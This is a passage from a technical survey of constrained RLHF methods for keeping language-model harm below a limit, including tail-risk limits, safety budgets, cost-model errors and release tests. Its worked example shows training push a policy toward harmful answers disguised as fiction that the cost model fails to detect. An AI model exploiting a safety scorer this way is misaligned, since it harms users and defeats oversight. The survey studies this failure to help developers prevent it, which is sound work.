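A simpler alternative is to limit a percentile, for example by requiring 85% of responses to have a cost below zero. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) warns that percentiles often understate the risk because they don't reflect how bad the more extreme outcomes are. If the harmful responses in the example had a cost of +50 instead of +5, the 85th percentile would stay at −1, while the average of the worst 20% would rise from 2 to 24.5. The paper's method controls CVaR without retraining the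 model and guarantees the result for a finite sample.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of tail limits in a language-model tuner. Its method, RAD, sorts the harm scores of the trained and reference policies and compares them rank by rank. It then adds up the improvements, with the option of giving the worst ranks more weight, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to push the total towards a target.

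This total leaves out any ranks that get worse. With equal weights and a target of 10, a policy could pass by lowering the safest 90% of its costs by 12 points each, for a weighted total of 10.8, while the worst 10% became more harmful. The paper's guarantee is strongest when no rank gets worse, which Chittepu and colleagues say typically happens near convergence. Putting all the weight on the worst ranks mostly prevents a policy from passing this way.

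The experiments used a three-billion-parameter model trained with three random seeds, and the cost model scored its responses. The share of safe responses was 93% for Safe RLHF, 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for RAD with CVaR weights. The CVaR version had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and its responses were less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, with the rest tied. That difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. Two versions with more gradual weights did better, winning 28% to 30% of comparisons and losing 20% to 21%.

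*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the share of worst cases after training. The method takes the worst responses to each prompt separately and then averages over prompts, so one prompt can still offset another. If the model always gives the same two answers in the two-prompt example, the result is again −2.5. The offsetting does less damage here because the method keeps improving the score instead of stopping at a limit.

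Tests on a 70-million-parameter model suggest that the right share of worst responses to train on depends on the task. On safety prompts, a model trained on its worst 10% of responses scored better than one trained on its worst 90%, both on the worst 20% (8.48 against 5.57, where higher is safer) and on the worst 80% (9.14 against 8.74). On a film-review task, training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% raised the score for the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the score for the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79, and results varied widely between seeds.

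Tail limits also need more data. In a batch of 128 responses, the worst 10% is about 13 responses, and the worst 1% is about one. A multiplier based on so few responses will be much noisier than one based on the batch average.

### A safety budget for each episode

Sauté RL, the method that Sootla and colleagues compared with PID control, sets a limit on every episode and has no multiplier. Each episode starts with a safety budget d. Every step subtracts its cost, and the policy sees the remaining budget as part of its input:

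z ← (z − cost)/γ, starting from z = d.

Here γ is the discount factor, which was 1 in the Sauté experiments. If the budget is 10 and the first three steps have costs of 3, 4 and 2, the remaining budget is 1. If the remaining budget z falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the task reward. Costs can't be negative, so safe steps never refill the budget. Episodes also can't share their budgets.

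Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and the best policy has a finite expected loss, that policy stays within budget with probability one. A real run uses a finite penalty and a neural network, so it only approximates this result. In one balancing task, a policy that did not receive the remaining budget as an input became too cautious and performed much worse.

In the same task, policies trained with an average limit favoured the task from some starting positions and compensated by favouring safety from others, so they met the limit only on average.

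The table gives the mean cost per episode, followed by the 90th and 99th percentiles, all measured during training.

| Method | Robot arm (budget 10) | Point robot (budget 20) | Car robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier | 6.44 / 12.44 / 14.85 | 19.21 / 52.00 / 55.05 | 16.65 / 51.00 / 64.07 |
| Multiplier with PID control | 5.68 / 10.02 / 10.94 | 18.24 / 52.00 / 59.78 | 13.72 / 48.00 / 83.00 |
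| Multiplier with CVaR limit | 7.81 / 13.90 / 17.41 | 0.93 / 0.00 / 33.02 | 1.02 / 0.00 / 39.00 |
| Sauté RL | 4.51 / 8.78 / 9.12 | 0.19 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.00 / 0.00 |

With the ordinary multiplier, the point robot met its limit on average, but at least one episode in ten cost 52 or more. Sauté RL nearly eliminated such episodes and earned slightly less reward (2.77 against 2.96). Its mean cost was 0.19 and its 99th percentile was zero, so the rare episodes with any cost averaged at least 19. The CVaR version, which targeted the worst 1% of episodes, came close on the two navigation tasks but failed on the robot arm, where none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

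Sauté RL doesn't prevent violations during training, and Sootla and colleagues didn't test it with several limits at once. They also acknowledge that limiting harm in every episode can be too strict for some uses.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text. Its system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and searches among possible continuations while tracking a safety budget for the response. With it, 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's responses were safe, as were 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. The paper proves that responses are safe with probability approaching one if a safe policy exists and the search finds the best one. A practical search can fall short of this guarantee, as it did with Alpaca-7B.

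### Multipliers that vary by state

Another way to prevent compensation is to give each situation its own limit and multiplier. In the batch example, the multiplier for a dangerous prompt would rise because its response has a cost of +5, while the multiplier for a harmless prompt would fall to zero. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that a single multiplier makes a policy too cautious in safe states and leaves it unsafe in dangerous ones.

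Predicting these multipliers with a neural network creates a new kind of drift. Once the policy learns to avoid a hazard, it collects little data there, and training on other states can lower the penalty the network predicts near the hazard, even though the hazard remains. The network can also predict a high penalty for safe states near a hazard.

The 2026 method, ALaM, combines the quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian with a different way of training the network. Instead of moving the network's parameters by gradient ascent, it calculates a target for each state,

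max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

and trains the network to match it. F(x) is the expected number of future violations from state x, with later ones counting for less, and ρ is the strength of the quadratic penalty.

Since F can't be negative, these targets never fall below the current λ(x). With a limit of zero violations, ALaM is therefore a one-way penalty like RePO. The experiments allowed F to reach 0.1 to avoid excessive caution, which lets a multiplier fall in states where expected harm is below 0.1.

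On eight simulated robot tasks with five seeds each, ALaM gave the best overall balance of reward and safety among the methods compared. Training oscillated more when gradient ascent replaced the targets. In a navigation task, the learned multipliers rose around obstacles as the robot moved faster and needed more room to brake. The convergence proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly and that the reward and future harm have a kind of curvature that neural policies generally lack. A language model may train on each prompt only once, so the multiplier for that prompt would depend almost entirely on what the network had learned from similar prompts.

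Limits on total harm are still useful when there are also limits on single states. *MDPO* (2026), a method for robot hands, limits both the total harm in an episode and the harm in each state, and adjusts the strength of each limit separately. Neither limit alone gave the best trade-off between safety and performance.

### New limits and new solvers

Some of these methods change the requirement the policy must meet, while others, such as PID control, change only how training tries to meet it. In the point-robot test, PID control left the 90th percentile at 52. In the batch with 10% dangerous prompts, any solver that enforces an average limit of zero starts from a measured slack of 0.4.

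| Method | What the limit covers | Change to the solver | λ in the 10% batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | None | Falls |
| PID control | Average cost | Faster, damped updates | Falls |
| RePO | Every response | λ never falls | Rises |
| CVaR limit | Worst share of responses | None needed | Rises if the share is below 60% |
| Sauté RL | Every episode | Budget replaces λ | No λ |
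| ALaM | Every state | Multiplier network, quadratic penalty and targets | Rises for dangerous prompts only |

A developer can change the limit without replacing the solver. Sootla and colleagues built their CVaR baseline from an existing Lagrangian method by replacing only the ordinary average with an average over the worst cases. On the point robot, this cut the 90th percentile from 52 to zero.

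## Errors in the safety score and changes to the limit

A tuner can enforce a limit only on harm as the cost model scores it. If the model underrates harm, a policy can score within the limit while actually exceeding it, whether the limit covers an average, the worst cases or every response. The limit can also be too strict for any policy to meet, and some methods then loosen it automatically.

### A high multiplier with four times the permitted harm

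In the boldness example, if the cost model scores harm at a quarter of its true size, λ is 5 instead of 2.5 and true harm is 0.16, four times the limit.

Although λ has doubled, the penalty for a unit of true harm is now only 5 × ¼ = 1.25 units of reward, half of what is needed to enforce the limit. If the cost model registers a share k of the harm, λ settles at 2.5/√k and true harm at 0.04/k.

| Share of harm measured | λ | Measured cost | True harm (limit 0.04) |
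|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 11.2 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 3% | 0 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

As the cost model underestimates harm more severely, λ rises until the measured cost stays below the limit even at x = 1, at which point λ drops to zero. Overestimating harm lowers λ. If the cost model scores harm at four times its true size, λ settles at 1.25 and true harm at 0.01, and the policy gives up half the reward that the limit allowed. A developer therefore can't tell from λ alone how safe a policy is.

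### Why training makes the errors worse

The error in this example is the same for every response. Real cost models underrate the cost of some responses more than others, and training favours those responses. If the model underrates a response's cost C by e, the training objective is R − λ(C − e) = R − λC + λe, so each point of underrating adds λ points of reward. When the tuner raises λ to reduce harm, it also strengthens the incentive to produce harm that the cost model misses.

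Suppose a model can refuse a dangerous request, answer it openly, or answer it in disguise, for example as fiction. The cost model assigns a cost of 1 to the open answer and 0 to the other two. Either answer earns one more point of reward than a refusal. The limit on the average cost is 0.05, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.25 keeps the policy near the original model. If the policy is always the best one for the current λ, the tuner settles at a λ of about 1.6.

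| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 50% | 61% |
| Openly harmful answers | 49.5% | 5% |
| Disguised harmful answers | 0.5% | 34% |
| Harmful answers the cost model detects | 99% | 13% |

The measured cost has fallen by 90%, but the true rate of harm has fallen only from 50% to 39%. The cost model would still have a 99% detection rate if tested on the original responses.

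Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured a similar decline in reward models. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that had no chance of appearing at that point in the reward model's training data. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. When each response was paired with one from the initial model, the reward model agreed with a stronger model about which was better in 75.91% of supported cases but only 58.10% of unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

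Their remedy assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the other estimates unchanged. It prevented over-optimisation better than the methods they compared it with. A version for costs would assign unsupported tokens the highest possible cost. This version wouldn't help with errors on familiar kinds of response, and the reward model was wrong about roughly a quarter of those.

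Larger reward models and more training data also reduce over-optimisation, according to experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton described in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Another option is to combine several models and use the most cautious score, but Dai and colleagues object that the models may all make the same mistakes on unfamiliar responses.

### Stopping where the score stops being reliable

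In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used Lagrange multipliers to keep each learned score within the range where it still tracks quality. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They averaged several other measures of language quality and diversity as a stand-in for human judgement.

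Training on either reward alone first raised the score on this independent evaluation and then lowered it. The researchers call the reward value at this turning point a *proxy point*. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of reward values differed from the two separate proxy points, so the researchers estimated it by fitting a surface to the results of earlier runs and taking its peak.

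Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. The multipliers can be negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it rises past that point. A variant that only required each reward to reach its proxy point did almost as well, though one reward kept rising beyond it. Both beat ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers had chosen those weights from 10 trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. A third version, which maximised the rewards subject to upper limits, was less stable and did worse.

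The targets had to be fairly exact. Setting them 10% lower sped up early progress but reduced the final score, and setting them 10% higher pushed the rewards beyond their useful range. The researchers also searched for the proxy points within a single run, which saved a lot of computation. However, the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer.

Applied to safety, the method would set a lower limit on the measured cost as well as an upper one. Once a lower measured cost no longer means a safer response, reducing it further only trains the policy to exploit the cost model. Moskovitz and colleagues concede that every version of their method needs some access to the true objective, for example by pausing training to ask human evaluators. Their experiments used one small model and one dataset, and didn't measure harm.

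### Estimated and observed costs

In robotics, developers can often count violations directly, but many algorithms still update λ from a *cost critic*, a network that predicts the future cost of an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes using this approach to train simulated robots to navigate from camera images. The critic's predictions were too biased for the robots to learn safe policies, and standard corrections didn't help. The researchers attribute the bias to the robots' limited view, the use of experience from older policies and the way the critic learned from its own predictions.

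The researchers kept the critic for training the policy but updated λ from the real cost of each training episode. With a cost limit of 25 per episode, this produced safe policies on nearly all of six Safety Gym tasks, with three random seeds each. The four-legged robot ended slightly over the limit. Tripling the learning rate of λ made it much safer but lowered its reward somewhat. The paper doesn't give the size of the bias or plot the failed runs, so the evidence for the change is the researchers' account of what they tried.

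The boldness example shows why the change can work. If the critic's estimate is a quarter of the true harm, the policy maximises x − λx²/4, which gives x = 2/λ. When λ is adjusted using the observed harm, x², it keeps rising until it reaches 10, where x = 0.2 and true harm is 0.04. The critic's error is the same as before, but the higher λ compensates for it.

Observed costs can't make up for harm that the critic misses completely. The cost model gives the disguised answers in the example a cost of zero, so a larger λ adds no penalty to them. The observed cost would stay high and λ would keep rising while the policy moved from open to disguised answers. The high cost and rising λ would at least be visible in the training log.

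Moskovitz and colleagues made a similar change for text, replacing predicted rewards with the rewards received over the rest of each response. Early in training, inaccurate predictions had made limits appear to be met or broken when they weren't. For a chat model, however, the "observed" cost is usually the cost model's score. Having people label a sample of responses before each update of λ would be a closer equivalent. With 100 labels and a true harm rate of 5%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and 1,000 labels would reduce it to 0.7. A sample could be large enough to update λ even if it were too small to train the policy.

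### Limits that no policy can meet

Some limits come from outside the project. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) cites the 80% rule in some US laws, which sets a threshold for fairness between groups. Developers of chat models usually choose the limit themselves, in the units of a learned score. The limit of −3 in the later rounds of Safe RLHF is meaningful only with its cost model, and retraining that model can change how much harm the same limit permits.

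A developer can also set a limit that is impossible to meet. Suppose the cost model adds 0.05 to every score in the boldness example, even for a harmless policy. The measured cost then can't fall below 0.05, which is above the limit of 0.04. With a step size of 5, λ rises by at least 0.05 at every update. After 1,000 updates, λ is above 50 and x is below 0.01, so the policy has lost more than 95% of the reward it could safely have earned.

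Ramirez and colleagues treat a multiplier λ that never stops growing as a useful warning, because it often means that the limit can't be met. When the strictest policy only just reaches the limit, as with the zero-harm limit discussed earlier, λ grows more and more slowly. When the limit is out of reach, its curve approaches a straight line whose slope, divided by the step size, equals the remaining gap, which is 0.01 in this example.

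Capping λ removes this warning and also loosens the limit. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), which sets a limit for each training example, shows that capping the multipliers is equivalent to letting training exceed the limits for a fixed penalty per unit of excess. In the boldness example, the developer who capped λ at 1 and got a harm of 0.25 had in effect allowed extra harm at a penalty of one unit of reward per unit of harm.

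### Limits that relax themselves

*Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) makes the relaxation explicit by replacing the limit d with d + u, where u is the amount of relaxation, and penalizing that relaxation by h(u). Training optimizes the policy and u together. It loosens the limit until the increase in h(u) from a little more relaxation would equal the gain in performance.

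With the price h(u) = (b/2)u², this balance occurs when bu = λ. The relaxation is therefore λ/b, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) also derives. In the boldness example, the developer's choice of b gives these results:

| b | Harm | λ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.164 | 1.24 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.060 | 2.04 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.042 | 2.43 | 0.21 |
| No relaxation allowed | 0.040 | 2.50 | 0.20 |

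*Every Sample Counts* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, confirms that the original limit returns as the penalty for loosening it goes to infinity. Setting that penalty to zero removes the limit. If the penalty is linear, such as h(u) = 2u, the method becomes a fixed safety penalty with a coefficient of 2 wherever the original limit is exceeded or just met.

Some methods damp oscillation by pulling λ slightly towards zero. This has the same effect, with a strength of 1/b, so a developer who adds it for stability also makes the limit relax automatically.

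The requirements that are hardest to meet relax the most, since u grows with λ. This can help when the limits are guesses. Hounie and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise digits that had been shifted, rotated or resized, without knowing in advance how much tolerance to each change was useful. On shifted digits, accuracy was 95.21% with self-relaxing limits, 93.74% with strict limits and 94.64% with no limits. The method mostly relaxed limits on changes that didn't occur in the data.

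Their other experiment shows who can lose when a limit is relaxed. Many clients, each with its own images, trained a shared model under a limit on how far any client's error could exceed the average. The method relaxed this limit most for clients with many images from under-represented classes, the clients the limit was most likely to protect. The researchers ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared those of equal rank. In one test on clothing images, accuracy was higher than under strict limits at 92% of ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points, but the largest drop at any rank was 23.3 points. Hounie and colleagues intended this trade-off. In their method's favour, strict limits failed more often, both in training and for some outlying clients on new data.

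With several safety rules, the same mechanism would relax the limit most for the rule that most restricts usefulness. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) extends the approach to policies, for cases where the developer can't specify suitable limits before training.

### When relaxing a limit is drift

Relaxing the limit is legitimate when it was a provisional guess, the developer has authority to change it, and someone reviews the final value. A team that doesn't know whether a robot can keep its collision rate below 1% might use training to find an achievable rate, then decide whether that rate is acceptable. If a law or a safety case sets the limit and it can't be met, the right response is to stop, because the training team has no authority to change the limit, either directly or through the tuning of λ.

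Choosing in advance how heavily to penalize relaxing the limit isn't enough to prevent drift, because the amount of relaxation also depends on the reward. In the boldness example with b = 100, doubling the reward from x to 2x raises harm from 0.060 to 0.076. An ordinary multiplier would bring harm back to the original limit of 0.04. The increase is drift because nobody has changed the penalty for relaxing the limit or the original limit itself, or decided that more harm is acceptable, even though the algorithm is solving the problem it was given.

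The developer can set a maximum for u, so that the harm limit can't exceed a known value, and can log the relaxed limit, d + u, next to the original limit, d. If a report compares the final policy only with the relaxed limit, the original limit no longer helps hold the developer accountable. When a faulty cost model makes the limit impossible to meet, as in the example with 0.05 added to every score, the developer should correct the scores before changing the limit.

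### Separate data for the multiplier

A large model can learn to stay within a limit on its training examples but exceed it on other data. Cotter and colleagues therefore train the model on one dataset and update the multipliers on another. If the model has merely memorised safe answers to the training prompts, its cost on the second set stays high and λ rises.

They prove a bound on the difference between the measured violation on the second set and the true one. When every loss is at most 1 in size and each constraint's values span a range of 1, the difference is less than

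√[(m ln(10/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n)]

with probability 1 − δ, where m is the number of limits, n is the size of the second dataset and ε is the precision of the search. For one limit, with ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this gives 7.3 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 2.3 for 10,000. A developer with a harm limit of 5% and 10,000 examples would have to aim for about 2.7%, before allowing for imperfect training.

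The formula doesn't depend on the size of the model, which is its main attraction for neural networks. But the proof assumes a procedure that finds a nearly optimal model for any set of multipliers, and its guarantee covers a random mixture of models from the run. A second version uses ordinary gradient descent but requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

The researchers also tested a simpler algorithm without a guarantee. The task was to separate two overlapping groups of points while detecting at least 97% of one group. Over 10 random splits, using separate data brought the models closer to this target on new examples, with slightly lower accuracy. The benefit was greatest for the largest networks, which overfitted most. The ordinary method trained on both sets combined, so both methods used the same amount of data.

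For a chat model, the second dataset would be prompts that the policy never trains on. This protects against memorised prompts but not against a faulty cost model. If the same cost model scores both sets at a quarter of their true harm, λ still settles at 5 in the boldness example. The second set needs human labels or an independent cost model to reveal the cost model's error.

### High-confidence tests before release

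*Seldonian algorithms* return a model only if it passes a statistical safety test, and otherwise return no solution. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) is an early account of the approach, and Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply it to chat models. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains the policy with a multiplier and a deliberately pessimistic cost, which is the average plus a margin for uncertainty. It then scores the policy's responses to prompts kept out of training and releases the policy only if

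average excess cost + t × s/√n ≤ 0.

Here the excess cost is the score minus the limit, s is its standard deviation, n is the number of test prompts, and t comes from a standard statistical table. At 90% confidence, t is about 1.28 for a large test. If s is 5, a policy's average score must be at least 0.10 below the limit when tested on 4,000 prompts, and at least 0.65 below it when tested on 100.

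Under the theorem, the method releases a policy over the limit at most 10% of the time at this setting. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it never did. Thirty trials without a failure are barely enough to support a failure rate below 10%, since a true rate of 9.5% would produce that result one time in 20. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials are stronger evidence about the pessimistic training than about the test's ability to stop a bad model.

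In a separate comparison with five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF met the three loosest, with one run for each. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more harmless in 46% of comparisons on 100 new prompts and less harmless in 29%. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on the cost model, though the sample is small.

The guarantee assumes that the average test score follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for a large test, and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who rephrase their requests break the second assumption. The test also limits only the average score, so it has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

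The most serious problem is that the safety test uses the same cost model as training. More test prompts reduce random error but not the cost model's bias, so a policy that exploits that bias can pass with high confidence. Chittepu and colleagues also left out the training term that gives Safe RLHF's cost scores a fixed zero, so adding 10 to every score could turn a pass into a failure without changing the ranking of responses.

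Human labels on the test responses would address both problems. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck, as it does when choosing among checkpoints. When no candidate passes, going back to the base model is safe only if the base model is safe. The theorem assumes that this outcome counts as safe.

### Refreshed cost models and new attacks

The most direct way to correct an exploited cost model is to retrain it on responses from the current policy. In the disguised-answer example, a random sample of 1,000 responses contains about five disguised ones before the policy is trained and about 336 afterwards. Labellers would then find the blind spot easily, and the new cost model would have enough examples to learn from.

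If the new cost model detected every disguised answer, the measured cost would jump from 0.05 to 0.39 on the day of the change, even though the policy was the same. That jump is an estimate of the harm the old model had missed. The developer can check that it isn't just a change of scale by scoring a fixed set of human-labelled responses with both models. The starting value of λ also matters after a refresh, since the policy may continue to do harm while λ is still too low.

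Safe RLHF refreshed its cost model in every round, but it also added new prompts and continued training the policy, so its results don't show how much the refresh alone helped. Refreshing removes the errors that labellers can find, and the next round of training starts to select for the rest.

New adversarial prompts help when the existing ones no longer elicit harmful responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends supplementing a high score from the learned model with attack prompts, held-out human judgements and checks that scores match real outcomes. A developer needs some attacks in the data that update λ and others reserved for the final test, because success against an attack used in training no longer predicts how the policy will respond to an unfamiliar one.

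## Methods that fix the coefficient in advance or do without one

Developers can keep the penalty coefficient from falling during training by fixing it in advance, either at a calculated value or at one so high that its exact size hardly matters. They can also enforce the limit at every update without a coefficient, or build the safety condition into the reward. Each approach still relies on something the developer measured or chose beforehand, and harm can rise if that measurement or choice is wrong.

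### Calculating the multiplier once

When training includes a KL penalty with coefficient β, and the reward and cost models stay fixed, a developer can find the correct λ using only responses from the reference model. For any λ, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to ρ(y) exp((R − λC)/β), where ρ is the reference model. The developer can therefore sample responses from the reference model, weight each one by exp((R − λC)/β), and estimate the average cost that a fully trained policy would have at that λ.

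The disguised-answer example from the previous section shows the calculation. In that example, β is 0.25, either kind of answer earns one extra point of reward, and the cost model detects only the open answers. The weights are 0.5 for refusals, 0.495 × exp(4(1 − λ)) for open answers, and 0.005 × e⁴, or about 0.27, for disguised answers. Open answers make up the permitted 5% of the total when λ is about 1.6, and finding this value requires no training.

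Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, built a training method on this idea. They minimise the dual function, which in the notation used here is

D(λ) = β × average over prompts of ln(average over reference responses of exp((R − λ(C − d))/β)).

This function is convex in λ, and its slope equals the limit minus the average cost of the best policy for that λ. It is therefore lowest at the λ that dual ascent searches for, provided that Slater's condition holds. After finding λ, Huang and colleagues label pairs of responses according to R − λC and train the model once with DPO.

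They tested the calculation on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 2, they predicted the change in the average safety score and then trained a model. At λ = 0.75, for example, they predicted a gain of 2.82, and the 95% interval for the measured gain ran from 2.49 to 3.07. Six of the eight predictions fell within their intervals, and in the other two cases the trained model scored as safer than predicted.

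The same cost model produced the predictions and the measurements, so their agreement confirms the mathematics but does not show that real harm fell. In a separate evaluation by GPT-4 Turbo, the method produced the safest model at any given level of helpfulness among those compared, including the original Safe RLHF model. Each run took about 15 hours on one graphics processor.

The number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The estimate of λ settled with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict limits. An overestimate errs on the side of safety, but sampling can also miss rare harmful responses. If the reference model gives a particular harmful response one time in 1,000, 88% of samples of 128 responses won't include it, although training could make it common.

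Huang and colleagues also prove that, with imperfect score models, the policy misses the safety target by at most an amount proportional to the cost model's error. However, they measure that error on the reference model's responses, before training has selected for responses that the cost model scores wrongly. In the disguised-answer example, the error by their definition is only about 0.1 because disguised answers are rare at first, but after training, true harm exceeds the limit by 0.34.

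*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026) uses the same dual function without training the language model. The average cost of the best policy never increases as λ rises, so a binary search finds the right λ. The system then samples several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest R − λC.

In tests on two three-billion-parameter models, values below the calculated λ broke the limit, and values above it met the limit but made the answers less helpful, as the theory predicts. For the Llama model, λ was 0.6. Separate reward and cost models rated the selected answers as more helpful than those of SafeDPO, which does retrain the model, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which uses an adjustable multiplier, still gave the best overall balance in these tests, so it is the better option when the developer has the resources to train the model.

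GPT-4o-mini, the judge, gave the selected answers almost the same ratings whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2. The researchers attribute this to the judge because its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the two score models. That is plausible, but the ratings would also stay flat if a higher λ mostly selected answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. Only human labels could distinguish between the two explanations.

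A theorem bounds the gap between the estimated λ and the true one, but its constants grow exponentially with the size of the scores. If rewards and costs are no larger than 1, the search covers λ up to 2, and β = 1, reducing one of its error terms to 0.1 would take more than 600 billion responses per prompt, so the real evidence for the method is its experiments. The theorem also covers only complete responses. Using λ to steer text one token at a time is a heuristic, and by the score models' ratings, most versions that did this were less helpful than the model they started from.

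Calculating λ once prevents it from falling in response to false slack during a run. It can still be wrong if the sample or cost model is flawed, or if a setting changes afterwards. If the cost model in the example detected both kinds of harmful answer, the correct λ would be 1.74, which would hold harmful answers at 5%. If the developer then switched to a reward model that gave those answers two extra points instead of one, and kept the old λ, harmful answers would rise to 74%. An adjustable multiplier would respond to that rise, but a fixed λ would not, so the developer has to recalculate it after every change to the reward, the cost model, β or the mix of prompts.

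### Penalties on violations alone

A fixed penalty can give the constrained solution without an exact coefficient if it applies only to cost above the limit. Training then maximises

R − κ max(0, C − d),

where κ is the fixed penalty coefficient. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this has the same solutions as the constrained problem at each policy update if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. Optimisation textbooks call this an *exact penalty*.

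In the boldness example, a weighted sum gives the right answer only when the coefficient equals the multiplier, 2.5, while an exact penalty gives it at 2.5 or any higher value.

| Coefficient | Harm with a weighted sum | Harm with a penalty on the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |

The sharp corner at the limit makes this possible. A squared penalty has no corner and is almost flat just above the limit, so it barely discourages small violations. In the example, harm settles at 0.051 with a penalty of 100 times the squared excess, and at 0.041 with 1,000 times. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, states that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity.

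An exact penalty also solves the cosine problem that no weighted sum can solve, minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.2. But the coefficient must be larger than the theorem suggests. Raising sin x from 0.2 to 1 lowers the cosine from 0.98 to 0 and incurs a penalty of 0.8κ, so κ must be above 1.22, six times the multiplier of 0.204. Where there is a duality gap, even a developer who knew the multiplier could set the penalty too low. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism of fixed penalties because they consider them proper methods of constrained optimisation.

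Nobody knows the multiplier in advance, and choosing a very large κ allows larger errors. P3O, the algorithm of Zhang, Shen and colleagues, estimates a new policy's cost from situations that the old policy encountered, and they prove that the worst-case error from this shortcut grows in proportion to κ. It can raise κ step by step up to a cap, or keep it fixed after normalising the reward and cost estimates. The fixed version worked across tasks, although normalisation makes κ's real effect depend on how much those estimates vary. In their robot tests, P3O outperformed both CPO, which the next part describes, and a Lagrangian version of PPO.

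Zhang and colleagues likewise fixed the factor at 5 when they compared safe-learning methods on six tasks, because they had no practical way to compute the largest multiplier. They warn that this multiplier may be infinite when no available action is safe enough. An exact penalty then gives only an approximate answer, which their method corrects in a second stage.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* applied the idea to chat models in 2025. It fixes the coefficient and penalises the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Its theorem bounds this excess by ε if the coefficient is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of the reward. The proof assumes that the best feasible policy has a reward of at least zero. If rewards can be negative, the bound can fail. Suppose a safe answer earns −1, and a harmful one earns +1 and costs 0.6 more than the limit. With ε = 0.5, the theorem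 requires a coefficient of at least 2. At 2, the harmful answer scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is higher than the safe answer's −1, so the policy prefers it and exceeds the limit by 0.6, which is more than ε. Doubling the required coefficient to 2R_max/ε restores the bound.

The practical version uses a moderate coefficient, which the researchers chose by trying several values. A high fixed value of 30 kept every tested response within the safe region but made many of them much less helpful. In practice, a single batch that exceeds the limit triggers a very large update, which probably explains part of the lost helpfulness, even though raising an exact penalty beyond the necessary level changes nothing in theory. *CSPO* also warns that large coefficients amplify gradient noise and can make a policy too cautious.

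To separate the penalty's effect from that of a new cost model, the researchers trained all four combinations of the two and asked people to judge the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Lagrange multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF's | Fixed penalty on the excess | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Lagrange multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
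| New | Fixed penalty on the excess | 93.6% | 90.3% |

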